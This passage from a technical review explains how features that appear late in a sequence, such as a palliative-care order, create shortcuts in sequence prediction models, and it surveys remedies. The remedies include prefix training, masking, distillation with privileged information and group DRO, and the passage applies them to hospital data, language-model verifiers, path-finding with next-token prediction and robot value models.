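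One study tested seven methods on 12 prediction tasks, using event logs from loan applications, hospitals, traffic fines and manufacturing. Methods with a separate classifier for each prefix length were always less stable than methods with one classifier for all lengths. Two classifiers trained separately can disagree about the same case, so a prediction may change just because a different classifier made it. The separate classifiers were sometimes very accurate on short prefixes, but their AUROC could drop suddenly from one length to the next.

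High temporal stability doesn't show that a model predicts well. A model that always predicts the base rate has a stability of exactly 1. In one of the hospital tasks, a model reached a stability of 1.000 with an AUROC of 0.490, slightly worse than chance.

Developers can make predictions steadier by averaging each one with those before it. Exponential smoothing replaces the latest prediction with

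$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_t + \alpha\, s_{t-1}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the past. (This $\alpha$ is separate from the one in the per-step loss.) Smoothing consistently improved stability in these experiments but usually lowered the AUROC, because the smoothed prediction reacts late to important news. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a jump from 50% to 90% at first raises the smoothed risk to only 58%, and it takes seven events to pass 80%. For a late feature that is legitimate, such as a sudden fall in blood pressure, such a delay could make the warning useless. The separate classifiers gained most from smoothing and sometimes improved on both measures.

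### Short prefixes and long sequences

Many short prefixes contain almost no information about their label. With cross-entropy loss, the best prediction for such a prefix is the frequency of the outcome among similar cases, so these examples teach the model to be uncertain when it should be. However, a large network may memorise the labels of individual cases instead, especially when the dataset is small.

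Leaving out the shortest prefixes reduces this risk, but the model is then not trained at those lengths. In the gesture study, when Wang, Zhang and colleagues allowed their system to stop after four observations, it did so for 97.5% of the gestures and its macro-F1 was 22%. Raising the minimum to eight observations raised macro-F1 to 86%. If a hospital needs predictions in the first hour, its developers should keep the first-hour prefixes and accept that many predictions will be close to the base rate.

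Long sequences can dominate a training set of all prefixes, since each sequence adds one prefix per event. In one of the hospital logs used by Teinemaa and colleagues, the median case had six events and the longest had 217, so the longest would count about 36 times as much as a typical one. They limited the cases in that log to eight events because very long cases had made their classifiers worse and few cases of the rarer class lasted that long.

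Short cases also affect measured performance. On several tasks, AUROC fell as prefixes grew longer, although the models had more information. Teinemaa and colleagues found that this happened because short cases, which are closer to their end and easier to predict, had finished and dropped out of the test. When they tested only long cases, AUROC stayed level or rose.

Developers often draw the same number of snapshots from every case, as Sherman and colleagues did, to keep long sequences from dominating. This can turn length into a new shortcut. Suppose all sepsis records last 40 hours and all others last 77, roughly the averages in the Duke study. If developers pick one random hour from each record, they pick hour 10 from about one in 40 sepsis records but only one in 77 others. The ratio of sepsis cases to other cases is then about 1.9 times as high among the hour-10 snapshots as among the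 real patients at hour 10. A model trained on these snapshots will overestimate the risk of sepsis early in the stay.

To avoid this, developers can first draw a time from $q(t)$ and then pick a random patient who is still in hospital at that time, as the formula for $L_{\text{prefix}}$ requires. This also lets them limit the influence of very long stays by giving late times less weight.

Rules based on a fraction of the sequence also make the choice of training snapshots depend on the length of stay. Under a rule that skips the first 20%, a snapshot at hour 12 stays in the training set if the patient spends two days in hospital, but not if the stay lasts five days. The training data for hour 12 then contain only short stays. The squared weights add to the problem because at hour 24, the two-day stay has a raw weight of 0.25 and the five-day stay 0.04. This probably matters little for gestures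 that last a few seconds, but the length of a hospital stay is closely related to its outcome. Developers of a hospital model should define both the minimum length and the weights in hours since admission.

### Prefixes that share a case or a future

Prefixes of one case are nearly identical and have the same label. If a patient's prefix ending on Tuesday is in the training set and the one ending on Wednesday is in the test set, a model can score well by memorizing the patient. Developers therefore have to assign whole cases to training or testing before cutting them into prefixes. Teinemaa and colleagues trained on the first 80% of cases by starting date and tested on the rest. They also deleted training events that overlapped with the test period, because one of their features was the number of cases open at the time.

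Splitting by case isn't enough if one person contributes many cases. Lang and colleagues divided their 1,975 catching attempts at random, so the same people were in the training and test sets. *COMPASS* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did the same with short segments of recordings from medical and wearable sensors. Its classifier has an equally weighted loss at every prefix and chooses when to stop. On six datasets, it had the best average ranking of the methods they compared.

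It also stopped at the first opportunity in at least 92% of cases. On one dataset of sleep recordings, it detected apnoea with an AUROC of 0.986 after using an average of 4.5% of each one-minute segment, or less than three seconds. An apnoea usually means a pause in breathing of at least ten seconds. Three seconds could still be informative, because apnoeas often occur in runs and affect the heart rate between pauses. But a model could also learn to recognise a patient from other segments of the same recording and predict apnoea because that patient often has it. Chung and colleagues list tests on new people as future work.

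Prefix training also assumes that developers can reconstruct what the record contained at time $t$. If later values have overwritten earlier ones, as with a corrected laboratory result stored under its original date, cutting the record at a random time doesn't remove the later values, and using more cut points repeats the error in more training examples.

Filling in missing values before cutting the sequence into prefixes has the same effect. Düsing and Cimiano estimated missing values by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side. If a patient's lactate is 2 at hour 4 and 6 at hour 12, this method fills in a value of 4 at hour 8. A model making a prediction at hour 8 therefore has some information about a rise that the laboratory won't measure until hour 12. All their models share this flaw, so it should affect the comparison between them less than it affects their scores.

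Developers can avoid the second problem by cutting each sequence before filling its gaps with the last known value. Overwritten values are harder to repair. If the hospital keeps a log of every change, developers can use it to restore the earlier versions. Otherwise, they have to leave out the affected features, or start storing each version and wait until there are enough new cases to train on.

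## Hiding, delaying or reusing the late feature

Prefix training requires records of each case from before it ended, so a developer who has only final snapshots can't use it. It also doesn't help with a feature that should never have been in the data. The alternative is to change how the model uses the late feature or what it has to predict.

### Removing the feature

Deleting diagnostic codes that billing staff write after discharge is an easy choice. The codes aren't available for predictions during the stay, so removing them loses nothing in practice, even if the test score drops.

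Deleting a feature that is valid once it appears makes predictions from that point on less accurate. Without its flag, the six-step model is right 68.3% of the time at both step 5 and step 6. That is the best possible at step 5, but with the flag the model could have reached 98% at step 6. A hospital that deleted blood pressure because it falls late would lose the warning in the final hours and the earlier readings too. Removing a doctor's order from the model's inputs makes most sense if the people who receive the predictions already know about the order.

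Excluding the patients who have the late feature is worse than removing the feature. Albu and colleagues warn against selecting patients by anything that happens after the prediction time. Keeping only patients who never received a palliative-care order does this, because nobody knows on the first day who will later receive one.

Removal also fails if another feature carries the same information. Suppose the developers delete the flag from the six-step example but overlook a second field, such as a transfer to a hospice bed, that agrees with the flag 95% of the time. That field matches the label 93.2% of the time (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02), so a logistic regression gives it a weight of log(0.932/0.068) = 2.62, more than the five early bits can contribute together (at most 2.03). At step 5, the field is empty for everyone and the model treats it as negative, so it again predicts negative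 for every case. Any leftover field that matches the label more than 88.4% of the time would have the same effect.

Developers can check whether the remaining features still reveal the deleted one by training a second model to predict it from them. If the model succeeds, the features it uses most may need to be deleted too. These will probably include low blood pressure, which is one reason doctors write the order, so someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which features to delete.

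Testing suspected features one at a time can miss all of them, as with the two identical flags in the earlier masking example. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight added clues, such as a border or a colour tint. Randomising one clue rarely changed a network's answer, and a test that counted changed answers found none of the clues in three of five runs. A test that measured the change in log-odds found all eight.

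### Hiding it at random

Developers can hide a late feature from the model in a random share of the training examples instead of deleting it from all of them. The model then has to fit those examples using the remaining data. Like prefix training, this works even when the early bits add no information once the flag is known.

How developers code a hidden value makes a large difference. Suppose they hide the flag in half of the final snapshots in the six-step example and code a hidden flag the same way as a negative one. A positive case then appears to have a negative flag 51% of the time, and a negative case 99% of the time. The value −1 therefore contributes log(0.51/0.99) = −0.66 instead of −3.89. At step 5, this contribution is outweighed if four or five of the five bits are positive, but not if only three are, and accuracy is 62.5%.

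When "not yet known" has its own code, a hidden flag contributes nothing to the prediction, because flags are hidden equally often in positive and negative cases. The model predicts from the bits when the flag is hidden and mostly from the flag when it is visible.

| Share of flags hidden in training | Code for a hidden or missing flag | Accuracy at step 5 | Accuracy at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
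| None | Same as negative | 50% | 98% |
| 50% | Same as negative | 62.5% | 94.1% |
| 80% | Same as negative | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| 50% | Separate | 68.3% | 98% |

Masking looks as good as prefix training here only because a final snapshot without its flag is identical to a snapshot from step 5. In real records, other features change over time too. If developers hide the palliative-care order in Saturday's chart, the chart still contains Saturday's blood pressure, and the model learns nothing about how a dying patient's chart looks on Tuesday. Hiding the last few steps of the whole record is closer to prefix training, and is a mild form of random truncation. The number of hidden steps should vary, because records that always stop 24 hours before the end bring back the problem of outcome-aligned sampling.

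Developers also have to hide related features together. If they hide a palliative-care order and a do-not-resuscitate order independently, each half of the time, at least one will still be visible in three-quarters of the examples from patients who have both.

### When the indicator leaks

The separate code can itself reveal the outcome if people decide whether to fill in a field, as they do in hospitals. This can't happen in the six-step example, because the flag arrives at step 6 in every case. Suppose a hospital chart has a field for the result of a discussion about palliative care. By the final snapshot, doctors have filled it in for 90 of the 100 patients who die and 45 of the 900 survivors. Whether the field has an entry is then a late feature too. A model that uses only this feature will assign a risk of 67% (90 of 135) to patients with an entry and 1.2% (10 of 865) to the rest. On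 the first day, when the field is empty for nearly everyone, the model will assign almost all patients a risk of 1.2%, although about 10% of them will die.

Randomly hiding entries only partly corrects this. If developers hide half of them by giving them the same code as an empty field, the "not known" group contains 55 patients who die and about 878 survivors, a risk of 5.9%, which is still too low.

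A code is safer if it doesn't depend on the patient. For example, the software could mark the field "too early" for every patient during the first 24 hours. In training, the developers would apply that code to a random half of the stays, whether or not the field had an entry, so the risk in that group would be the correct 10%.

### Changing the target

Instead of labelling every snapshot with the outcome of the whole stay, developers can have the model predict the risk in the next interval, such as the next 24 hours:

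$$h(t) = \Pr\left(\text{outcome between } t \text{ and } t+\Delta \mid x^{(t)},\; T \geq t\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of the interval. If a patient dies on Saturday, Monday's snapshot now has the label 0 and only the last day's snapshots have the label 1. This suits genuine changes just before an event, such as falling blood pressure, because the model can use them when they are informative without treating their absence on Monday as a sign that the patient will survive the week. It doesn't stop the model from depending on a doctor's order once there is one.

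Training a model to predict death within the next 24 hours shortens the warning it can give. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die, 10 of them in the first 24 hours. The average predicted risk on day one should then be 1%, and the model isn't trained to identify the 90 patients who die later.

Developers also need to know when each outcome happened. This generally rules out diagnostic codes as labels for acute events. Albu and colleagues also note that staff may document an assessment only at the end of the day, which could put an event in the wrong interval. Some targets also require data on competing events, such as discharge, which ends the risk of dying in hospital.

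When a feature records a decision, developers can make that decision part of the outcome. The fictional hospital's model would then predict death or a palliative-care order, whichever comes first. The Sepsis-3 definition similarly includes cultures and antibiotics. The order can't serve as an input, because every prediction comes before it. Five survivors received an order, so the number of positive cases rises only from 100 to 105. The two patients who already have an order on day one need no prediction.

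The combined target depends on local practice, though. A hospital whose doctors raise palliative care early will have more positive cases than one whose doctors wait, even if the patients are equally ill. A high predicted risk could also lead doctors to place the order that the model predicts. The decision may leave an earlier trace, such as a note about a family meeting the day before, which then becomes the new late feature.

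### Using the late feature only in training

Deleting a late feature discards whatever it could contribute to learning. *Learning using privileged information* means training a model with information that won't be available when the model is used. In *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) credit Vapnik and Vashist (2009) with the first systematic study of this approach.

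A common method is *distillation*. Developers first train one model, the teacher, on everything, including the late feature. They then train a second model, the student, on earlier data only, with a loss that combines the true label $y$ and the teacher's prediction $s$:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell\left(f_{\text{student}}(x^{(t)}),\, y\right) + \lambda\,\ell\left(f_{\text{student}}(x^{(t)}),\, s\right)$$

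where $\lambda$ controls how closely the student imitates the teacher. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, cite two conditions for this to help. The teacher has to be more accurate than a model without the extra information, and its knowledge has to be in a form that can improve a rule based on the ordinary inputs. The first is easy to check, but the second isn't.

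If a feature nearly gives away the outcome, a teacher that uses it will predict accurately, but its predictions will help the student little. Take a group of patients with identical early data, half of whom will die. The student should learn to predict 0.5 for them, but their labels are all 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. If the teacher has a flag that is right 98% of the time, its predictions are 0.98 and 0.02, with a variance of 0.23. They are almost as noisy as the labels, so training on them instead helps no more than adding less than 10% more patients. If the teacher instead has an intermediate measurement that is right 70% of the time, its predictions are 0.7 and 0.3, with a variance of 0.04. Training on these helps as much as having about six times as many patients, provided that the teacher has estimated the 70% accurately.

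Karlsson and colleagues studied systems in which each measurement is a linear function of the previous one plus random noise. Their method learns each step separately, then chains the steps from the first measurement to the outcome. They proved that, on average, it is at least as good as any unbiased method that uses only the first measurement and the outcome. But with a single intermediate measurement, the advantage disappears if that measurement determines the outcome exactly.

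On real data, the method improved predictions of Alzheimer's disease four years ahead and of the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It generally improved six-hour forecasts of air pollution in Chinese cities, but it made a 24-hour forecast worse, perhaps because small errors accumulated along the chain.

*Generative Diffusion Prior Distillation for Long-Context Knowledge Transfer* (Udayangani, Nandakishor and Palaniswami, 2026) tests distillation on intensive-care records. The teacher predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, and the student from only the first 24. The student's AUROC was 0.702 without distillation and 0.745 with it, compared with 0.760 for the teacher, so distillation closed almost three-quarters of the gap. The method trains a generative model on the teacher's internal features and uses it to fill in what the student's features lack. Training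 the student to copy the teacher's features directly gave an AUROC of 0.735.

The teacher helped much less when the student's training data contained unequal numbers of deaths and survivors, raising the score from 0.760 to 0.769. Researchers often balance a dataset by discarding cases from the larger class, so the student trained on balanced data may have had far fewer patients to learn from.

Provodin and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the amount of data. In an artificial task with 200 training examples, distillation raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.95. With 2,000 examples, the plain model also reached 0.95. On four larger real datasets, distillation brought no clear gain. One of these has a typical late feature, whether an online shopper clicks on a product or puts it in the basket before buying it. A teacher with this information predicted purchases with an AUROC of 0.866,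 compared with 0.816 for the plain model and 0.814 for the student.

A program may learn nothing from imitating a perfect teacher. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a program that has to write a string of identical bits but initially writes each bit at random. The teacher also sees the last bit of the program's own attempt and writes that bit at every position, so it always succeeds. But the program can't predict that bit from the ones before it, so the best imitation of the teacher is to keep writing random bits.

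*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of related methods, concludes that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the inputs available at deployment, and harmful if the student would have to presuppose or memorise it. By this standard, a palliative-care order that follows a week of decline is a better source of training signals than one that follows a sudden stroke.

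Developers can try to filter out what the student can't learn. In *Learning from the Future*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student to predict which product or business a person would choose next, using a teacher that also had the person's later choices. They skipped the training examples on which teacher and student disagreed most. Ranking scores were on average 19.8% higher than with ordinary training. In a closer analysis of one network, the student kept about half of the teacher's gain. Skipping examples raised one score by about 7% on a video-game dataset but made little difference on another dataset.

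This task may suit distillation better than predicting death does. The teacher scores tens of thousands of products, while the label identifies only one, so the teacher's predictions contain far more detail. Using the later choices as ordinary training inputs was less successful. A network trained this way scored nearly 20% lower on average than one trained only on earlier choices, although the two also differed in design.

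### Reweighting and worst-group training

Other remedies keep the features unchanged and change which examples count most. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes adding samples to balance the relationship between a spurious feature and the target. Reweighting balances this relationship without new samples.

Du and colleagues describe one version, in which developers train a model on the suspected shortcut alone and give each example a weight of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that this model assigns to the correct answer. With the fictional hospital's final snapshots, the weights are:

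| Group | Patients | Weight per patient | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died, with an order | 80 | 0.059 | 4.7 |
| Survived, with an order | 5 | 0.941 | 4.7 |
| Died, without an order | 20 | 0.978 | 19.6 |
| Survived, without an order | 895 | 0.022 | 19.6 |

Deaths and survivals now have equal weight both among patients with an order and among those without one, so the order no longer predicts death. The main model has to use other features. Its probabilities need recalibrating afterwards because deaths make up half of the total weight.

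But 25 patients account for half of that weight. The 20 who died without an order may also be unusual, for example because they died suddenly, before anyone could discuss palliative care. They are a poor substitute for the 98 patients who have no order on day one and die later in the stay. Reweighting doesn't help at all if the earlier data don't predict death among patients with an order or among those without one.

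*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) trains for the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_\theta(x),\, y\right) \mid g\right]$$

where $g$ is a group such as "died, without an order". Developers need to know which feature is the shortcut and what value it has in every training example. This is easy if the order has its own column in a database, but much harder if the only trace is a phrase in a doctor's note.

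Some methods guess the groups instead. *Just Train Twice* first trains a model briefly, then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong. Alavi points out that the method still uses group labels in the validation data.

### Several shortcuts at once

A remedy for one shortcut can make errors involving another more common. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, demonstrated this with composite pictures of cars. The task was to tell urban car types from country ones, and the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the answer 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both of these clues pointed the wrong way:

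| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO with both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Using labels for one clue reduced the errors from that clue but more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by the other. Using labels for both clues reduced all three drops, but accuracy on pictures like those in the training set fell from 97.6% to 91.6%.

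Guessing the groups didn't solve the problem. The standard network relied mainly on the background after one pass through the training data, and more on the object after two. The groups guessed by Just Train Twice therefore depended on when its first stage stopped. Stopping after one pass increased errors from misleading objects, and stopping after two increased errors from misleading backgrounds.

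Later methods did better on these pictures. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports worst-group accuracy of 28.4% with standard training, 55.8% with Just Train Twice and 75.2% with group DRO. Its own method, which trains two models together without group labels, reached 71.6%. These scores depend on very few training examples in the hardest groups. According to *GRIT* (2025), both clues are misleading in only 10 of the 4,000 training images for each label.

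Alavi's explanation is that the removed shortcut had sometimes been helping. In a simplified linear model, each clue has a fixed strength $s_j$, and the feature that developers want the model to use has a strength $s_c$. If that feature points the right way, the prediction is correct when

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{correct clues}} s_j \;>\; \sum_{\text{misleading clues}} s_j$$

The comparison includes only clues that the developers haven't neutralised. If they neutralise a clue that happened to be correct, the remaining support for the correct answer falls, and a misleading clue may outweigh it even though that clue is no stronger than before. A larger fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model has come to rely more on the remaining shortcut.

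Experiments with networks mostly agreed with this account. On photographs of birds, neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only a watermark was misleading. But it raised accuracy for the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and neutralising the watermark as well raised that group's accuracy to 98.2%. In the pictures with eight clues, neutralising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points when only clues among the other four were misleading.

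For late features, the most important group is patients who will die but have no orders yet. If the model can't distinguish a missing order from a negative one, it treats every missing order as evidence of survival, so these patients are the worst group in Alavi's model. Neutralising one order can then only help them, but the model will still make the wrong prediction until the early data outweigh all the remaining orders combined. This is why the overlooked hospice field, whose weight was 2.62, was enough to spoil the six-step model.

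Alavi's results also favour randomising clues over reweighting when there are several. Four clues were each right 95% of the time, so the expected number of images with all four misleading was only 0.05 in a training set of 8,000, which left almost nothing to reweight. Accuracy for the worst group was 34.4% when reweighting with group DRO and 70.9% when randomising all four clues.

However, the randomising has to be thorough. On the bird photographs, exact edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.0%, while edits by an image generator gave 78.9%, largely because many of them failed to change the clue. An order in its own database column is easy to randomise exactly, but edits to a doctor's notes would probably miss some hints of palliative care, much as the image generator missed some clues.

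## When a loss at every position is not enough: language models, verifiers and robot value models

In a written solution to a mathematics problem, the late feature is the final answer. A language model can write many solutions to the same problem, and developers often train a second model, called a *verifier*, to estimate which are correct. The label for each training solution usually depends only on whether its final answer matches the answer key. A verifier that learns from finished solutions can therefore memorise the right answer to each training problem and learn little about the reasoning.

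### Scoring unfinished solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, compared two kinds of verifier. They had a version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school problems. One verifier was trained to predict a solution's label only after its last token (a token is a word or part of a word), while the other was trained to predict the finished solution's label after every token. They then checked how often each verifier's top-ranked solution to a new problem was correct.

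The every-token verifier learned more slowly at first but ended up ahead. It was still improving late in training, while the last-token verifier soon showed signs of overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that predicting after every token makes a verifier judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answer. They didn't test this directly, but it fits how they built the data. All 100 solutions to a training problem share one correct answer, so once a verifier has memorised it, the earlier steps add no information beyond the final number, as with the flag in the six-step example. Halfway through a solution there is no final number yet, so the verifier has to use the steps, or at least estimate from the problem how often solutions to it succeed.

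That test used only finished solutions. Developers now also want scores for unfinished ones, for instance to abandon a bad attempt early. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score after step $t$ as

$$q_t = \Pr(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x,\, s_{\leq t})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $s_{\leq t}$ stands for the steps so far. Prefix training estimates the same kind of probability for a hospital stay. But nobody can rerun a patient's future, whereas a language model can complete the same half-written solution many times, and the share of correct endings is an estimate of $q_t$.

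Such verifiers are usually called "outcome reward models", but the name doesn't specify how they were trained. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), some researchers use the term in its original sense, for a verifier trained with a loss at every token, while others use it for any model that predicts whether a finished answer is correct.

Some reward models learn only from whole solutions, even though developers use them to score parts of solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a type that gives each token a score and adds up the scores. Ordinary training constrains only the total. Suppose a correct three-step solution should score 6. Step scores of 2, 2 and 2 fit the label as well as 0, 0 and 6, but after two steps the running total is 4 in the first case and 0 in the second. Gao and colleagues instead applied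 the outcome label at every token, to the average score so far.

They measured how well the models found the step at which a solution goes wrong (an F1 score) and how often the models picked a correct solution from several finished ones (in percent):

| Base model | Finding errors, whole-solution training | Finding errors, every-prefix training | Picking solutions, whole-solution training | Picking solutions, every-prefix training |
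|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

The gain is much larger for finding errors, where scores for partial solutions matter. Some of that gain may not come from the prefixes, because the solutions in the error-finding test also had a different layout from the training solutions, and the new method changed the loss in other ways, such as dividing by length.

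Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of early and late prefixes. With Qwen3-0.6B, favouring early prefixes raised the error-finding score from 39.1 to 40.1, and favouring late ones lowered it to 37.2. Late weighting was best for picking finished solutions to one set of problems, at 46.5% compared with 43.1% for early weighting. The differences are small, but Llama 3.2-1B showed the same pattern. These results support choosing the weights $q(t)$ to match the points in the sequence at which people will use the model.

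### When the training data reveal the answer

Ordinary language-model training already has a loss at every position, because the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. During training, those earlier tokens come from the correct text, a practice called *teacher forcing*. When the model generates text, it continues from its own output instead.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple task on which this training fails. The model receives a map of numbered nodes in which several arms of equal length lead away from a centre. Given the end of one arm as the goal, it has to write the path from the centre to that goal. Suppose the centre is node 7 and the two arms are

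$$7 \to 3 \to 9 \to 4 \to 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 7 \to 5 \to 1 \to 8 \to 2$$

The prompt lists the eight links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (2). The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8, 2. With teacher forcing, the model can learn to predict it as follows:

1. It copies 7 from the prompt.
2. It has to choose between 3 and 5. To do better than a guess, it must connect one of them to the goal, for example by tracing the links back from 2 to 8, from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5.
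3. It now receives the correct 5 as input, whatever it predicted. The list has only one link that starts at 5, and that link leads to 1.
4. It finds 8 and then 2 in the same way, from the correct node before each.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the rule in the last two steps the "Clever Hans cheat". The model learns it easily, and those positions then produce almost no loss and stop contributing to training, much as in gradient starvation. Only the choice between 3 and 5 still produces a loss, which gives little guidance because the model needs three correct lookups in a row, and a chain with one wrong lookup does no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each lookup, there would be 1,000 possible chains, and only one would reduce the loss.

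When generating a path, the model picks 3 or 5 at random and then follows that arm to its end, which is the wrong end half the time. Scoring each token separately would largely hide this fault. Given the correct earlier nodes as input, the model always gets four of the five tokens right and gets the remaining token right half the time, so its token accuracy is 90%, but it writes the correct path only 50% of the time.

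Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three kinds of model on 200,000 maps and tested them on new maps of the same shape. All three did about as well as choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that node's arm to its end, except on maps with 20 arms, where they had trouble fitting even the training data. The results for the largest model, GPT-2 large, are percentages of correct answers. Path lengths include the centre.

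| Training | 2 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of arm | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Teacher forcing | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| First choice only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Whole path, no revealed nodes | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Path written backwards | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

Writing the path backwards makes the task easy because each node is then one lookup from the one before it, but this works only if someone knows in advance that the reverse order is easier. The more general remedy, in the fourth row, is "teacherless" training, which replaces the revealed nodes with meaningless tokens so that the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. The node just before the goal takes one lookup, the one before that takes two, and the model can build up from these to the first choice. This method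 still failed on the 20-node paths, and of the two smaller models, one solved only the easiest maps and the other solved none.

The leak here is the revealed answer rather than a late observation. Each prediction uses only earlier tokens, which are also available when the model is in use, though they may then be wrong. For the first choice, the input is identical in training and in use. Adding more prefixes wouldn't help, because training already includes every prefix of the answer. Putting more weight on the first choice doesn't help either, since in the third row of the table it has all the weight and accuracy is still at chance. The later positions could have taught the model the intermediate lookups, but the revealed nodes made those lookups unnecessary.

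### Replies to the path-finding result

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirms the failure on maps with as few as nine nodes but disputes what it implies about next-token prediction. Small changes made the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing: hiding or replacing some of the revealed nodes, setting the goal at a random point along the arm, or mixing arms of different lengths. With a random goal or mixed lengths, the model can still use the Clever Hans cheat, so blocking it can't be essential. Frydenlund instead attributes the success to including easier versions of the problem. If the goal is node 1 instead of node 2, the model needs only a single lookup to choose node 5, and it can extend that skill to longer chains.

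The changes worked only on small maps. Random goals also succeeded in only three of 20 runs when conditions were close to the original ones, with a fixed training set instead of a constant supply of new maps.

Whether a model learns the task depends heavily on arm length. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models to name only the first node. A small transformer learned the task when each arm had three nodes beyond the centre but failed with four, the shortest length in the table above. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed up to five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These limits are generous, because a model passed if it did reliably better than chance. Models trained to write out the route back from the goal before answering solved maps with 20 steps after only 20 training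 updates. The path-finding failure is therefore mostly a limit on what a model can learn to work out without writing anything down.

Another remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens ahead. At the centre of the map, it then has to predict the second node of the arm as well as the first. The second node is closer to the goal, so finding it takes one fewer lookup. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on maps with two five-node paths. After training, the model still wrote one token at a time.

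They also tested maps that branch at every node, so that the revealed nodes no longer determine the next one. Ordinary training then began to work as the data or the model grew, which supports the original account of the shortcut. But predicting further ahead still did better in most settings, so it must also help in some way other than making the shortcut less useful. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding values that satisfy many conditions at once, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. On an arithmetic puzzle, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

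Predicting further ahead doesn't always solve even the original task. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens ahead failed on maps with five arms and paths of length five. A model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear had perfect accuracy. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy but unstable training for models that fill in hidden tokens in any order.

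It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a model trained on novels might learn to write contrived plots, because it predicts a resolution only after seeing the events that lead up to it. They did not test this. In their other experiment, a model learned three-digit addition from fewer examples when they hid the earlier digits of the answer during training.

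### Robot value models that follow the clock

A robot value model estimates from video how close a robot is to completing a task, such as putting bread in a basket. Developers can use these estimates as rewards when training the robot, so if the estimates keep rising steadily after the robot has dropped the bread, training can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained such a model on more than 7,000 hours of video. It receives eight frames from a clip and predicts the number of seconds left at each one. The label for frame $i$ is

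$$v_i = \max(0,\; t_G - t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the frame and $t_G$ is the time at which the task is complete. There is a loss at every frame, and no frame needs to contain a feature that gives away the outcome. The arrangement of the frames can be enough.

If a clip lasts 40 seconds and the frames are five seconds apart, the labels are 35, 30, 25 and so on to 0. A model can fit this pattern from each frame's position in the sequence, or by subtracting five from its previous estimate, with little attention to the bread. The pattern is correct for a clip that leads steadily to success, but the model will still count down during a failed attempt. The Duke sepsis model could use the length of the hospital record in a similar way.

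Huang, Zhang and colleagues changed the training in three ways. They sampled frames at irregular times, so the labels no longer fell in equal steps. They also shuffled the frames in half of the training sequences and let the rest occasionally jump backwards, so a frame's position no longer revealed how much time was left. Finally, they restricted attention, which lets one part of the input affect another, so that the model could not use its value estimates for other frames when estimating the value of a given frame. This prevented it from extrapolating from its earlier estimates.

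They tested the model on 976 robot attempts of varying quality from six datasets that were not in the training data. The score is Kendall's $\tau_a$, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.

| Training | Average $\tau_a$ |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.704 |
| Without the attention restriction | 0.611 |
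| With evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 |

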